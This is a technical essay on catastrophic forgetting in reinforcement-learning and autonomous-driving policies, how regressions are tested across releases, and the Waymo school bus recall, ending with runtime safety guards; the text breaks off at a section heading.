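The best-known demonstration is by Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, which first appeared in 2016. They designed a very easy game. A player stands on a hill at a position *s* between 0 and 1, starting between 0.25 and 0.75. Each turn, the player moves 0.01 up or down, plus random noise of about the same size, and earns a reward equal to *s*. The game ends if the player goes past either end and falls off. The solution is to climb until the edge is close and then step back.

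The agent was a deep Q-network, or DQN, a standard design for learning video games. For each position *s* and action *a*, it estimates the total future reward, *Q*(*s*, *a*), and it normally takes the action with the highest estimate. After a move that earns reward *r* and leads to position *s*′, training shifts the estimate towards a target:

*y* = *r* + max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′),

where the maximum is over the next actions *a*′. (This leaves out the usual discount on later rewards.) The agent keeps its recent experience in a store called a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it.

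The DQN soon learned to stay away from the edge. With further training, it began moving right on every turn, which from the middle of the hill means falling off after about 50 turns. Moving right is better on nearly all of the slope. Once the falls had dropped out of the replay buffer, the training data had no examples of falling to correct the network when it extended that pattern to the edge. Keeping all past experience would only delay this, because the falls would become a smaller and smaller share of the total.

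In a second classic exercise, balancing a pole on a moving cart, the DQN also settled into a constant rate of failures. Lipton and colleagues ask readers to imagine a self-driving car that would keep avoiding pedestrians only if it hit a few from time to time.

### Giving the agent a memory for danger

The proposed remedy, intrinsic fear, adds a second network, the fear model, used only to predict catastrophes. After each catastrophe, the program puts the last few states before it into a danger buffer and the earlier states into a safe buffer, along with states from uneventful play. The fear model trains on equal numbers of states from each buffer and learns to output *F*(*s*), the probability that a catastrophe will follow state *s* within a set number of steps. Catastrophes are rare enough that the program never has to delete the danger states, so they always make up half of the fear model's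 training data, however long the agent has gone without a catastrophe.

The agent then learns from an altered target,

*y* = *r* + max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − λ*F*(*s*′),

where λ, the fear factor, sets how much a frightening state costs.

This might make the agent too timid, so Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on the lost reward. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 per turn, and the best possible policy is in the danger zone at most a fraction ε of the time. Fear then costs that policy at most λε per turn. The best policy under the altered reward must do at least as well under that reward, and its real reward is no lower, since fear only subtracts. So

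reward with fear ≥ best possible reward − λε.

With λ = 0.5 and ε = 0.001, the agent gives up at most 0.0005 per turn.

For a road car the bound is much weaker, because ε isn't small. On a two-lane road, oncoming cars pass a few feet away, and good drivers spend much of their time about a second from a possible head-on collision. If ε is 0.3, the same fear factor could reduce the reward by 0.15 per turn, out of a maximum of 1. The developer could reduce ε by defining danger more narrowly, but then the warning would come later. In Lipton and colleagues' pole experiment, a fear model that gave its warning only in the last five moves was too late for the agent to save the pole. They got better results by extending the danger zone to 20 moves.

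The bound also limits only the lost reward, not how often the agent dies. In the hill game, every agent with a fear model stopped falling off within 14 runs. A simpler fix, replaying catastrophes more often in the DQN's own training, did no better than the plain DQN. Lipton and colleagues conclude that the danger zone seems to be necessary. A plausible reason is that replaying the fall teaches the agent about the last step, but the useful decision came several steps earlier.

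Lipton and colleagues also tested the fearful agent on three Atari games, counting every lost life as a catastrophe. In Asteroids it scored higher and died less than the plain DQN. In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a road, it learned quickly, while the plain DQN never scored. In Seaquest it scored more points but died about as often as the plain DQN. Lipton and colleagues suspect that it had found a way of playing in which the extra points were worth the lost lives. The method treats fear as a penalty to be weighed against reward, so if the reward is high enough, training will produce a policy that accepts the penalty.

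### What happens when learning stops

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tested more directly whether continued learning was to blame. Their agent played Pong, the table-tennis video game, and they declared it a catastrophe for the paddle to go near the bottom of the screen. Another program intercepted every attempt, so they could count attempts without letting any succeed. The agent received a penalty for each one. After it had mastered the game, it still made this many attempts per game:

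| How the agent picks its actions | While learning continued | With learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| At random, according to the network's probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the action the network rates highest | 0.079 | 0 |

Switching learning off reduced the attempts in both rows. The top row alone would be weak evidence, since the difference of 0.009 is only a little over twice its standard error. The bottom row is much stronger evidence, since attempts fell from 0.079, with a standard error of 0.017, to none.

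The remaining 0.003 comes from random sampling. A policy that samples actions from the network's probabilities will occasionally pick a bad one, even if its probability is very low. A road car can avoid this by always taking its highest-rated path.

Saunders and colleagues also tracked the probability that the trained network gave to the catastrophic action, which kept moving between one in a billion and 0.3. A developer who freezes such a policy stops it from getting worse, but may have frozen it when that probability was high, and the swings start again with the next round of training.

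### Why a bigger penalty doesn't settle it

*Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) works out what happens to the learning signal when the penalty for a fatal crash is so large that no policy could gain from risking one.

They use overtaking as an example. A drive without an accident scores somewhere between −1 and 1, depending on how smoothly the car gets past. A drive with an accident scores −*r*, and accidents have probability *p*. Accidents therefore contribute −*pr* to the average score. If *pr* is much smaller than 1, a reckless policy that completes a few more overtakes can come out ahead. To prevent this the penalty must be well above

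*r* = 1/*p*.

For an accident probability of one in a billion, the penalty has to be more than a billion points.

Now consider how much the score *R* varies from one drive to the next. Its variance is the average of *R*² minus the square of the average of *R*. Accidents alone contribute *pr*² to the first term, and the average of *R* can't be further from zero than *pr* + (1 − *p*). So

Var(*R*) ≥ *pr*² − (*pr* + 1 − *p*)² ≈ *pr*²

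when accidents are rare and the penalty is at least 1/*p*. At *r* = 1/*p*, the smallest penalty that might work, *pr*² is also 1/*p*. With one accident in a billion drives, the typical deviation is about 32,000 points, while every drive without an accident scores between −1 and 1.

Averaging over *n* drives reduces the typical error to √(1/*pn*). To know a policy's average score to within 0.1, the developer needs

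*n* = 100/*p*,

or 100 billion drives. This is the same 100/*p* that plain simulation needs to estimate a failure rate to within 10%. Training is harder still, because it has to work out which change to the weights would improve the score. A larger penalty makes the noise worse, since a tenfold increase in *r* multiplies the variance by 100.

Engineers often reduce the noise in a score by subtracting a baseline, an estimate of the policy's usual score. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that the baseline would be just as hard to estimate, and they put safety outside the learned part. The learned part chooses aims, such as a speed and which cars to give way to, and a hand-written planner looks for a path that meets those aims within fixed limits. This design is an early version of the approach used in today's runtime guards.

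Large crash penalties and forgetting make each other worse. Once the policy has learned to crash only rarely, most batches of simulated drives contain no crash and reward only progress. When a batch does include a crash, the huge penalty may change the weights in ways that have little to do with the mistake.

Still, the argument applies in full only if the dangerous situation is as rare in training as it is on the road. If engineers know about the motorcycle problem, they can start each run a second or two before the possible collision, so that a careless policy crashes one time in ten. A penalty a little above 10 may then be enough, and about 1,000 runs give the precision that previously required 100 billion. Engineers can also penalise near misses, which are much more common than crashes. The difficulty therefore remains mostly for dangers that nobody has thought to stage and those that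 have dropped out of the training set because the policy seemed to have mastered them.

### From toy games to road cars

The hill-climbing agent was a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units, and the results are eight to ten years old. A commercial driving policy should be less prone to forgetting. Its weights are fixed between releases, so it can't gradually forget anything while a car is in service. Developers also normally train on a mixture of old and new data, while the DQN trained mainly on its own recent play.

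Mixing old data with new helps with forgetting, but it doesn't prevent dilution. Suppose a developer has 500 examples of a deadly situation among 10 million driving clips, or one in 20,000. If the collection grows tenfold and the situation doesn't turn up again, the share falls to one in 200,000, even if the developer retrains from scratch on everything. Engineers can give those 500 examples more weight in training, provided they still know which examples they are and why they matter.

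We therefore need to measure how much modern driving policies forget. *ContinualDrive* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) does this most carefully. It uses nuPlan, a public collection of real driving logs with a simulator, to test two planners that receive the positions of nearby objects and output a path. Each planner started from a fixed version that stood in for the deployed policy. The researchers then trained it further on seven groups of scenarios, one after another, and counted how many of 56 test scenarios it passed before and after. A planner passed a scenario if, over 20 seconds, the car caused no collision, stayed on the road in the right direction and made some progress.

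| Planner | What the training changed | Passed at the start | Passes lost | Passes gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF | All weights | 32 | 19 | 4 |
| PlanTF | Small added layers only | 32 | 12 | 4 |
| PlanTF | Added layers, with replay of old data | 32 | 9 | 5 |
| Diffusion Planner | All weights | 48 | 14 | 3 |
| Diffusion Planner | Small added layers only | 48 | 28 | 2 |
| Diffusion Planner | Added layers, with replay of old data | 48 | 1 | 2 |

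The worst result, in the fifth row, came from freezing the original weights and training only added layers, called adapters. Freezing the weights doesn't make the update safe, because the added layers still change the output in every situation. Replaying 512 stored examples from each earlier group almost eliminated the loss for that planner, though it helped PlanTF less. In the hill game, by contrast, extra replay failed. The most likely explanation is that these planners copy recorded human paths, so a stored example always has the same target, whereas a DQN's targets depend on its own changing estimates.

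Li, Mao and colleagues also tested the objection about mixed data by training on all seven groups shuffled together. The Diffusion Planner with adapters then had a nuPlan closed-loop score of 0.822, compared with 0.318 when the groups came one at a time. The deployed version had scored 0.823, so mixing prevented most of the damage, but the extra training gained nothing. The fully retrained PlanTF recovered less. It started at 0.528 and ended at 0.480 with mixed data and 0.258 without. On a larger set of 630 scenarios, the final version scored below the deployed one in all eight runs the team checked, including those with replay.

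Most of the Diffusion Planner's loss came from a single group, labelled "stationary". When another group followed it in training, the next update largely undid the damage, but when it came last, the damage remained in the final version. As with the swings in Pong, the quality of a release can therefore depend on when training happened to stop.

A developer can't assume that a scenario is still safe just because the overall pass rate has barely moved. A typical PlanTF update changed the result, from pass to fail or the reverse, in 26% to 29% of the scenarios outside the group it had just trained on. The overall pass rate fell by only 0.6 to 6 percentage points, because most of the gains and losses cancelled out. Some of these changes are noise, since two training runs that differ only in their random seed can disagree on as many as 13 of the 56 scenarios, but the overall rate can hide a new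 failure whether or not noise caused it.

Checking how closely the policy copies human drivers is not enough either. In all twelve PlanTF runs, the final version drove worse in closed-loop simulation than the deployed version, even though in six of them its planned paths were closer to the human ones.

These planners have only about 2 million and 6 million weights, but larger models also forget. In *The Blind Spot of Adaptation*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied vision-language models, which learn from huge numbers of pictures and texts before developers adapt them to driving. In one example, a general model had recognised kerbs and rocks, but the driving model built from it overlooked them and planned an unsafe path. This loss matters because developers use such models for their knowledge of unusual objects. Full retraining on driving data caused severe forgetting when conditions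 changed. Models adapted with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which learns a small correction to the weights, forgot less but drove less well. Models trained on many sources of driving data retained more than those trained on a similar amount from one source.

Mao and colleagues measured this mainly by asking the models to describe 1,000 rare scenes and having another language model grade the answers. A model could fail to mention a rock and still steer around it, so the test doesn't directly measure driving.

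*MindDrive* (2025) reports closed-loop tests of a vision-language policy that learns by trial and error. The policy performed best after two rounds of this training. With more training, its success rate on test drives fell from 55% to 45%, which the paper attributes to catastrophic forgetting. That is plausible, but the drop alone doesn't show whether the policy forgot old skills or learned bad new ones.

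In Guan and Li's work on policy editing, the original policy drove safely in 1,464 of 1,708 simulated scenarios and unsafely in the other 244. For comparison with their own method, they retrained all of its weights by reinforcement learning on the kind of scenarios it failed. The retrained policy drove safely in 111 of the 244 (45.5%), but it stayed safe in only 871 of the 1,464. It now failed 593 scenarios that it had previously handled, and the total number of unsafe scenarios almost tripled. A competent developer would mix in ordinary driving, so this result probably overstates what happens in industry. But it shows that training on a list of failures, the most natural response to one, can make a policy much less safe overall.

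### Leaving the old policy alone

Guan and Li's own method avoids most of this by never changing the original weights. A second network learns a correction δ(*s*), and a gate *g*(*s*), equal to 0 or 1, decides when to apply it:

edited action = π(*s*) + *g*(*s*)δ(*s*).

While the gate is closed, the car follows the original policy. The gate should open only when the original policy would eventually have an accident from the current state and some other action could still bring the car back to a state that the original policy can handle. To find such states, Guan and Li train one network to estimate whether the original policy will stay safe from the current state, and another to estimate whether, and how quickly, the car could get back to safety.

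In one scenario from real logs, the car is slowing for a red light when another vehicle moves in from the side. The original policy keeps braking, and the two collide. The edited policy speeds up slightly in three short bursts, none longer than a second, and gets past. When Guan and Li removed either of the first two bursts, the vehicles collided again.

Over the whole test, editing the policy made 117 of the 244 unsafe scenarios safe, which is the source of the 48% reduction. But it also made 13 safe scenarios unsafe, so the total fell from 244 to 140, or by 43%. That is still far better than the result from retraining.

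The proof of safety assumes that the car's surroundings evolve predictably, that the estimates are right, and that each disturbance leaves the car somewhere it can recover. In practice, the two estimates come from neural networks, which can be wrong in the rare situations that matter most. The edit is also specific to one policy. If the developer retrains the original policy for the next release, the states it can handle will change, and engineers will have to train the gate and the correction again.

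Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Refinement with Self-Aware Expansion for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, also divide driving between a general policy and specialised adapters. They freeze the general policy, pick out the training cases it handles poorly, and use reinforcement learning to train several small adapters on those cases. On the road, the system uses the adapters when their estimates suggest they are reliable, and otherwise uses the general policy. This should protect everyday driving, but it depends on the system detecting when it can't handle a situation, and learned systems tend to be worst at this when the situation is unfamiliar.

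Li, Mao and colleagues also tried a remedy called gradient projection, which needs no stored examples once training on a group is over. It removes the part of each update that would most affect how the network handles earlier groups' data. With this method, the Diffusion Planner lost only one pass and gained three in the main run. But projection and replay both began only with the second group, so neither protected the planner when the damaging group came first.

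### Penalising the path before the crash

Another approach is to build a policy that makes fewer fatal errors. *DriveSafer* (Sural and Rajkumar, 2026) starts with DiffusionDrive, a strong end-to-end model, and focuses on its worst failures. It uses NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores short planned paths in real scenes. A path scores zero if the car hits someone, leaves the drivable area or departs badly from the intended direction. The paper calls each of these a catastrophic failure.

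During training they add penalties for planned points off the road, for sudden movements and for coming too close to others. The last has the form

max(0, *d*_min − *d*),

where *d* is the distance to another road user and *d*_min is the distance the car should keep. This avoids much of the variance problem, because the penalty grows gradually as the path gets closer and applies to every scene with a near miss. The policy doesn't need a billion drives to encounter it.

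While the car drives, DriveSafer also generates alternatives to the model's preferred path, for instance by changing its speed or heading by 5% or shifting it sideways by less than a metre. It adds the model's second and third choices, scores them all against the map and the predicted movements of other road users, and picks the safest.

Together these changes cut the catastrophic failures from 653 to 340 in 12,146 scenes, a reduction of 48%. Most of the reduction came from cases of leaving the drivable area, which fell from 448 to 154. Each of those cases scores zero and so counts as a catastrophic failure, which means that all other failures fell only from 205 to 186. Collisions are presumably harder to remove this way, because a map shows where the road is but not what a pedestrian will do next.

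Sural and Rajkumar report that 313 scenes went from zero to a positive score, which is exactly the net reduction in zero-score scenes. Either no scene fell from a positive score to zero, which would be remarkable after retraining, or they reported only the net change. The distinction matters because what a developer most needs is a repair that creates no new failures. Sural and Rajkumar also didn't test whether the improvement would last through another round of training on different data.

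About one scene in 36 still ends in a catastrophic failure. NAVSIM's scenes are harder than average and its failures are mostly not fatal, so this figure doesn't estimate a death rate. But it shows how far the published measurements are from the errors that developers most need to rule out in a safety case. Researchers can measure forgetting when a policy fails in several scenarios out of a hundred. If retraining raised the chance of a fatal mistake from one in a billion drives to one in ten million, none of these benchmarks would detect the change.

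Developers also need to know which behaviour to protect before they can use these remedies. Replay requires a stored example, a fear model requires past catastrophes, and a penalty requires a defined offence. The remedies work for a known fault, such as passing a stopped school bus, as long as release tests confirm the correction. But a policy also avoids dangers that no engineer has listed. One release might slow down for a fallen cyclist because of how it learned to treat other obstacles, even though nobody trained or tested it on fallen cyclists. If the next release loses that behaviour, the developer has no record that it existed and may discover the loss only after a crash.

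## Testing whether a corrected fault stays corrected in the next release

A known fault can come back in a later release, even though it should be the easiest kind to keep out because engineers can test every release for it. Waymo's trouble with school buses is an example. Texas law requires drivers to stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus showing its stop signals, since children may be crossing. In 2025 Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past such buses. Waymo corrected the software that autumn, but a year later the regulator was still asking whether the correction had worked.

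### From an incident to a fleet update

Developers correct a driving policy in a cycle. After someone notices an incident, engineers work out the cause. They add training data, change a hand-written rule or do both, then retrain the affected parts. Next, they run regression tests, which are cases that earlier releases handled correctly or that engineers wrote after earlier faults. If the results are good enough, managers approve the release and the developer sends it to the fleet, usually in stages. Engineers also add the original incident to the regression tests.

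Waymo gave dates for most of these steps in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form on which a manufacturer declares a defect:

| Date in 2025 | Step |
|---|---|
| 20 August | Date of the release that introduced the fault |
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys that release broadly |
| 22 September | A car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then drives on before the stop arm retracts; Waymo's fleet monitoring picks this up |
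| October | Engineers look into a rise in such events, find a cause and write a correction |
| 30 October | A safety committee approves a hotfix, outside the normal release schedule |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo sends the corrected release to the fleet in stages |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall report |

The first known event and the end of the rollout were eight weeks apart. The recall itself changed nothing on the road, because all 3,067 cars it covered already had the new software. (The figure of 2,000 cars in some reports comes from NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened the investigation in October with an estimate.)

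According to Waymo, the fault came from two parts of the software that did no harm separately. Waymo had long designed its cars to get out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. The August release changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a Waymo car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, so the car drove on to clear the path.

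Waymo describes an old feature responding badly to new predictions. Its account doesn't describe a network losing a skill, so it doesn't support calling this catastrophic forgetting, though it looks a little like it.

These cars had stopped, or were stopping, for the bus and then moved off too soon. A test that ended once the car had stopped would have missed the error every time.

### Cases won and cases lost

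A developer can also miss a fault like this by comparing only the overall pass rates of two releases. In 2021 Sijie Yan and colleagues at Amazon introduced the term "negative flip" for a case that the old model gets right and the new one gets wrong. They found that a new image classifier could be clearly more accurate and still fail on a few percent of the pictures that the old one had recognised.

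Here is an invented comparison of two driving releases on the same 10,000 scenarios:

| | New release passes | New release fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old release passed | 9,640 | 60 |
| Old release failed | 160 | 140 |

The pass rate rises from 97% to 98%, and failures fall from 300 to 200. Only the 220 scenarios whose result changed bear on whether this gain is due to chance. The new release passes 160 that the old one failed and fails 60 that the old one passed. The difference is 100, and its typical error is about √220, or 15, so chance can't explain the gain. But 60 of the new release's 200 failures are new. If the 160 corrected failures are mostly harsh braking and a few of the 60 new ones are collisions with pedestrians, the new release is more dangerous despite its higher pass rate.

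So someone has to look at the 60 lost cases, and some will turn out to be noise. If both releases pass a scenario nine times in ten because small random differences in the simulation decide the outcome, the chance that the old one passes and the new one fails is 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%, even though nothing has changed. Running each lost case 20 times on both releases usually shows whether the loss is noise or real. If the old release passes 18 times and the new one 17, there is probably nothing to fix, but if the new one passes only five times, the loss is real.

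Published counts for driving are recent and come from research models, such as the planners that Li, Mao and colleagues retrained and the policy that Guan and Li edited. No robotaxi company appears to publish such counts for its own releases, though any that keeps its test results could easily produce them.

Yan and colleagues reduced negative flips by training the new model to stay close to the old one, especially on examples that the old one got right. This is a sensible precaution, but some flips remain, and it protects only behaviour that the examples cover. For a safety case, it seems wise to add a stricter rule that allows no confirmed loss in any scenario where the plausible harm is a death, whatever the gains elsewhere.

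### What a thousand clean tests prove

Suppose that engineers have corrected the school bus fault and want to know how often it could still occur. They create 1,000 independent variations of a stopped-bus encounter, with different speeds, distances, roads and light, and the new release handles all of them. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is

3 ÷ 1,000 = 0.3% per encounter.

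Suppose the fleet has 5,000 school bus encounters a week. A failure rate of 0.3% would then mean 15 illegal passes every week. The figure of 5,000 is plausible, since *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes a statement in which Waymo's chief safety officer spoke of "thousands of school bus encounters weekly". The engineers would need 15,000 clean variations to bring the limit down to one failure a week, and 780,000 to bring it down to one a year.

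A test of 1,000 encounters with stopped school buses could have missed the real fault. In *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter to Waymo, Austin's school district counted an average of 1.5 violations a week. If Waymo's cars encountered 500 stopped buses a week in Austin, the failure rate was 0.3%, and a faulty release would have had a 5% chance of completing 1,000 encounters without a violation. If they encountered 1,500 a week, the rate was 0.1% and the chance was 37%. Both weekly encounter figures are guesses. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA, the federal regulator, asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which is the count needed to turn a list of violations into a rate.

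The word "independent" carries much of the weight in this calculation. Engineers often start from a recorded incident and vary it. If their 1,000 tests are 50 variations on each of 20 recordings, and all the variations on one recording tend to pass or fail together, they have learned much less than 1,000 separate encounters would teach them. A standard correction from survey statistics divides the number of tests by

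1 + (*m* − 1)ρ,

where *m* is the number of variations per recording and ρ measures how alike their results are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With *m* = 50 and ρ = 0.5, the 1,000 tests are worth about 39, and the upper limit rises from 0.3% to about 7%. If ρ is 1, they are worth 20, and the limit is about 14%.

The variations also have to resemble situations the cars encounter on the road. In the Atlanta incident that prompted the federal investigation, on 22 September 2025, a Waymo came out of a side street next to a stopped bus. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and continued down the road past the extended stop arm. Waymo said the flashing lights and stop sign weren't visible from where the car approached, according to ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?* Tests in which the car meets a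 bus head-on would not reveal that problem.

### Passing the same test too many times

A fixed set of tests also loses value as engineers use it. Suppose they try 20 different corrections, each of which leaves the car failing in 0.3% of encounters, and keep whichever one passes all 1,000 tests. Each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, so the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

The engineers will probably get a clean result, and they may report it with "95% confidence" even though corrections that aren't good enough would pass the same test nearly two times in three.

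The problem is worse if engineers train the policy on the tests. If a release fails ten of the 1,000 variations and engineers add those ten to the training data, the next release may pass all 1,000. It may have learned to wait for school buses in general, or only in those ten situations, and rerunning the same tests can't distinguish the two. Its failure rate on new variations could still be close to 1%.

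The best-known check on how much reusing a test matters in practice comes from image recognition, and its results are fairly encouraging. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for two benchmarks that researchers had reused for years. Models scored lower on the new pictures, but those that had led on the old set mostly still led on the new one. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to slightly harder pictures rather than to tuning. However, the researchers who had reused the benchmarks were mainly choosing between models by their scores, whereas a developer naturally feeds each failed test back into training after an incident.

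Engineers can divide the cases into one group for training and debugging and another that only a separate team sees. That team reports only a pass or a failure, and has to replace its cases from time to time, preferably with encounters the fleet recorded after the engineers finished the correction. This is easy for school buses, which the fleet encounters thousands of times a week. For something the fleet meets twice a year, engineers may have just a handful of real examples, and holding back half of them leaves even fewer for training.

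### Carrying evidence over from an earlier release

Discarding the last release's record seems wasteful when it has driven millions of miles. The argument for carrying that record forward is that the new release mostly behaves the same way. If the old release was safe in an encounter and the new one does the same thing, the new one should be safe there too, so the developer only has to assess the encounters in which the two differ.

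Let *f*_old be the old release's failure rate per encounter, *d* the share of encounters in which the new release behaves differently, and *f*_changed its failure rate in those. Then

*f*_new ≤ *f*_old + *d* × *f*_changed.

Suppose that the old release has handled 100,000 stopped buses without a failure, which limits *f*_old to 0.003%. Engineers run both releases on recorded encounters and find that they differ in 1% of them. They then create 1,000 independent tests of the kind in which the releases differ, and the new release passes them all, so *f*_changed is at most 0.3%. The limit for the new release is

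0.003% + 1% × 0.3% = 0.006%.

At 5,000 encounters a week, that allows one failure about every three weeks instead of 15 a week. The engineers ran the same number of new tests as before, and the old record made them fifty times more informative. (The result combines two limits of 95% confidence each, so the overall confidence is at least 90%.)

This argument is good when three conditions hold. The cars must be driving in the same sort of traffic as before, because a clean record in Phoenix doesn't carry over to a city with different bus stops. The old record must include every failure, but when a car wrongly passes a bus that has no camera, the failure may go unrecorded unless the developer's own monitoring detects it. Everything around the policy must also stay the same, including the sensors, the maps and the people who advise the cars.

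Measuring *d* is the hardest part. After retraining, nearly every planned path will differ by a few centimetres, so engineers have to decide which differences count. For school buses, whether the car waited until the stop arm retracted would be a better measure than how closely the paths match. Engineers also have to follow each encounter to its end in closed-loop simulation, because two releases can behave alike for ten seconds and then diverge. They can use the recordings to find differences only in situations that someone has recorded.

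Developers have to estimate *d* by comparing how the releases behave, because a list of modified components can miss changes in what the car does. In Waymo's August release, the feature for clearing the path of priority vehicles "had previously been present", according to the recall report, so an engineer could have reasoned that its good record still applied. But a change to the prediction method can alter what the car does in any encounter with another road user.

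### Which violations came after the fix

News reports disagree about how many of Austin's violations followed Waymo's correction. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) mentions five after Waymo said it had updated the software. According to the district's letter of 20 November, those five of its 19 violations came after Waymo gave assurances about the updates in a letter of 5 November, the day the rollout began. All 19 took place by 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, and the rollout ended on 17 November. So none of the 19 happened after the whole fleet had the correction, though some of the cars in the last five violations may already have received it.

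Blad reports that the district's total had reached 23 by late January 2026, which leaves four for the period after the rollout. Three of these probably happened on 1 December, 12 January and 14 January, the dates that have become public. The Washington Times (2025) wrote on 12 December that there had already been at least three. But if two of the four happened in January, there could have been at most two by then. The newspaper may have mistakenly counted three late additions to the original 19.

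Four violations in about seven school weeks is a lower rate than 1.5 a week, but the cars were still passing buses. A district official told FOX Business that in the 1 December case, the bus had been standing with its lights flashing for nearly a minute (*US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*).

Other figures suggest that Waymo's diagnosis was incomplete from the start. In its recall report, Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, the earliest on 25 September, but Austin alone had counted 19 violations. The faulty release dates from August, yet Atlanta's schools had been recording cases since May, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). At least some of the cars must therefore have driven past buses for another reason.

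### A wrong answer from Michigan

No one has shown that the best-documented case after the correction involved the original fault. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on the case from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal body that investigates accidents. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

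Three human drivers then passed the bus. The Waymo sent a question to a remote assistant: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another driver went by. The assistant, who was in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus with the stop arms still extended. The car behind it followed, and nobody was hurt.

The driving software did the right thing at first, sooner than the people around it. A regression test of the software alone would have passed until the remote assistant's answer arrived, and it would have passed afterwards too if the simulated assistant always answered correctly. Engineers can test how the car handles wrong answers by feeding it some. They would then have to decide whether a remote assistant's "No" should be enough to overrule a car whose own cameras are pointing at a bus with flashing lights.

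Whether the fault came back that morning depends on how the developer defines it. If the fault is that cars drove on to avoid blocking priority vehicles, it may well have stayed corrected, but if it is that cars pass stopped school buses, it had not. The narrow definition helps an engineer find the cause, but a safety case needs the broad one, because a child crossing the road is in the same danger whatever made the car pass the bus.

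### What the recall query can and can't show

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall remedy was adequate. It covers 2,895 vehicles, 172 fewer than the recall did, presumably because some have left the fleet. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency as noting that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the remedy. NHTSA intends to find out what caused them. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026".

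A query isn't a finding that the correction failed, and the public can't check NHTSA's claim that most of the incidents it counted came after the rollout. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that the filing lists eight citations from Austin but marks the total as confidential. By the end of January, the two school districts had counted 25 incidents before the end of the rollout and apparently seven after it. NHTSA must therefore be leaving out many of the early incidents or including later ones missing from the districts' published counts, perhaps from Waymo's own records.

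Even if most of the incidents did come after the correction, that means little without knowing how much Waymo drove before and after it. The faulty release was in broad use for about nine weeks before the rollout ended, when Waymo drove roughly 2 million miles a week. About 36 school weeks then passed before the query, at perhaps 3 million miles a week on average, which makes six times as much driving. If exactly half of the incidents came after the correction, the rate per mile fell by about 83%. If six in seven did, the rate didn't fall at all. But if NHTSA's list stops early in 2026, soon after the agency sent Waymo its questions, the two periods are about equally long, and a majority after the correction would be strong evidence that it didn't work.

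If Waymo's claim about citations is complete, something has probably improved. Austin had four violations after the rollout, a little over one every two weeks. At that rate, we would expect roughly eleven more in Austin alone over the about 20 school weeks since the end of March, and the chance of none would be well under one in 10,000. But a citation requires a camera on the bus and a district that sends the ticket, and NHTSA is counting incidents more broadly.

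A spring and autumn without violations would also be evidence about later releases, not the November correction. If the cars were still passing buses in January and stopped after March, the November correction was not enough, and later changes probably explain the improvement. Those 20 weeks would put an upper limit on Austin's rate of about one violation every seven school weeks, averaged over the releases Waymo ran during that time.

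## Independent checks, restricted operation and gradual release

A developer that corrects a fault by retraining has to check each new release to make sure later training hasn't brought the fault back. It can avoid some of this work by putting part of the protection outside the learned policy. If separate software stops the car from driving into solid objects, retraining can't erase that protection, because it isn't in the policy's weights. Retraining also can't remove a restriction that keeps the cars off freeways. The safety case then depends partly on how well the check or restriction works, which engineers can often establish more easily than they can predict what a neural network will do.

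### A check on every command

A runtime guard is a separate check that can veto or replace the policy's action while the car is driving. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly simple one. Each time the policy issues a command, the guard works out from the scene which commands are safe and replaces the policy's command if it isn't one of them.

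To read the scene, the guard collects the positions of nearby objects, a map of the road, radar measurements and the path the policy plans to follow. It then applies five written rules, which cover obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights, pedestrians and steering at speed. For a red light at distance *d*, the highest speed from which the car can still stop is

*v* = √(2*ad*),

where *a* is the braking rate. With 20 metres to go and braking of 4 metres per second squared, that is about 12.6 metres per second, or 28 mph. If the car is going faster, the rule requires it to brake.

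Together the rules define a set *C* of allowed commands. If the policy's command *x*₀ (an amount of throttle or brake and an amount of steering) is in *C*, the car carries it out. Otherwise the guard substitutes the allowed command *x* closest to *x*₀, meaning the one that minimizes ‖*x* − *x*₀‖.

The obstacle rule applies only to objects close to the planned path, because a guard that braked for anything straight ahead would stop on bends for cars parked at the kerb. However, this restriction makes the guard partly dependent on the policy's plan.

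### How far behind to follow

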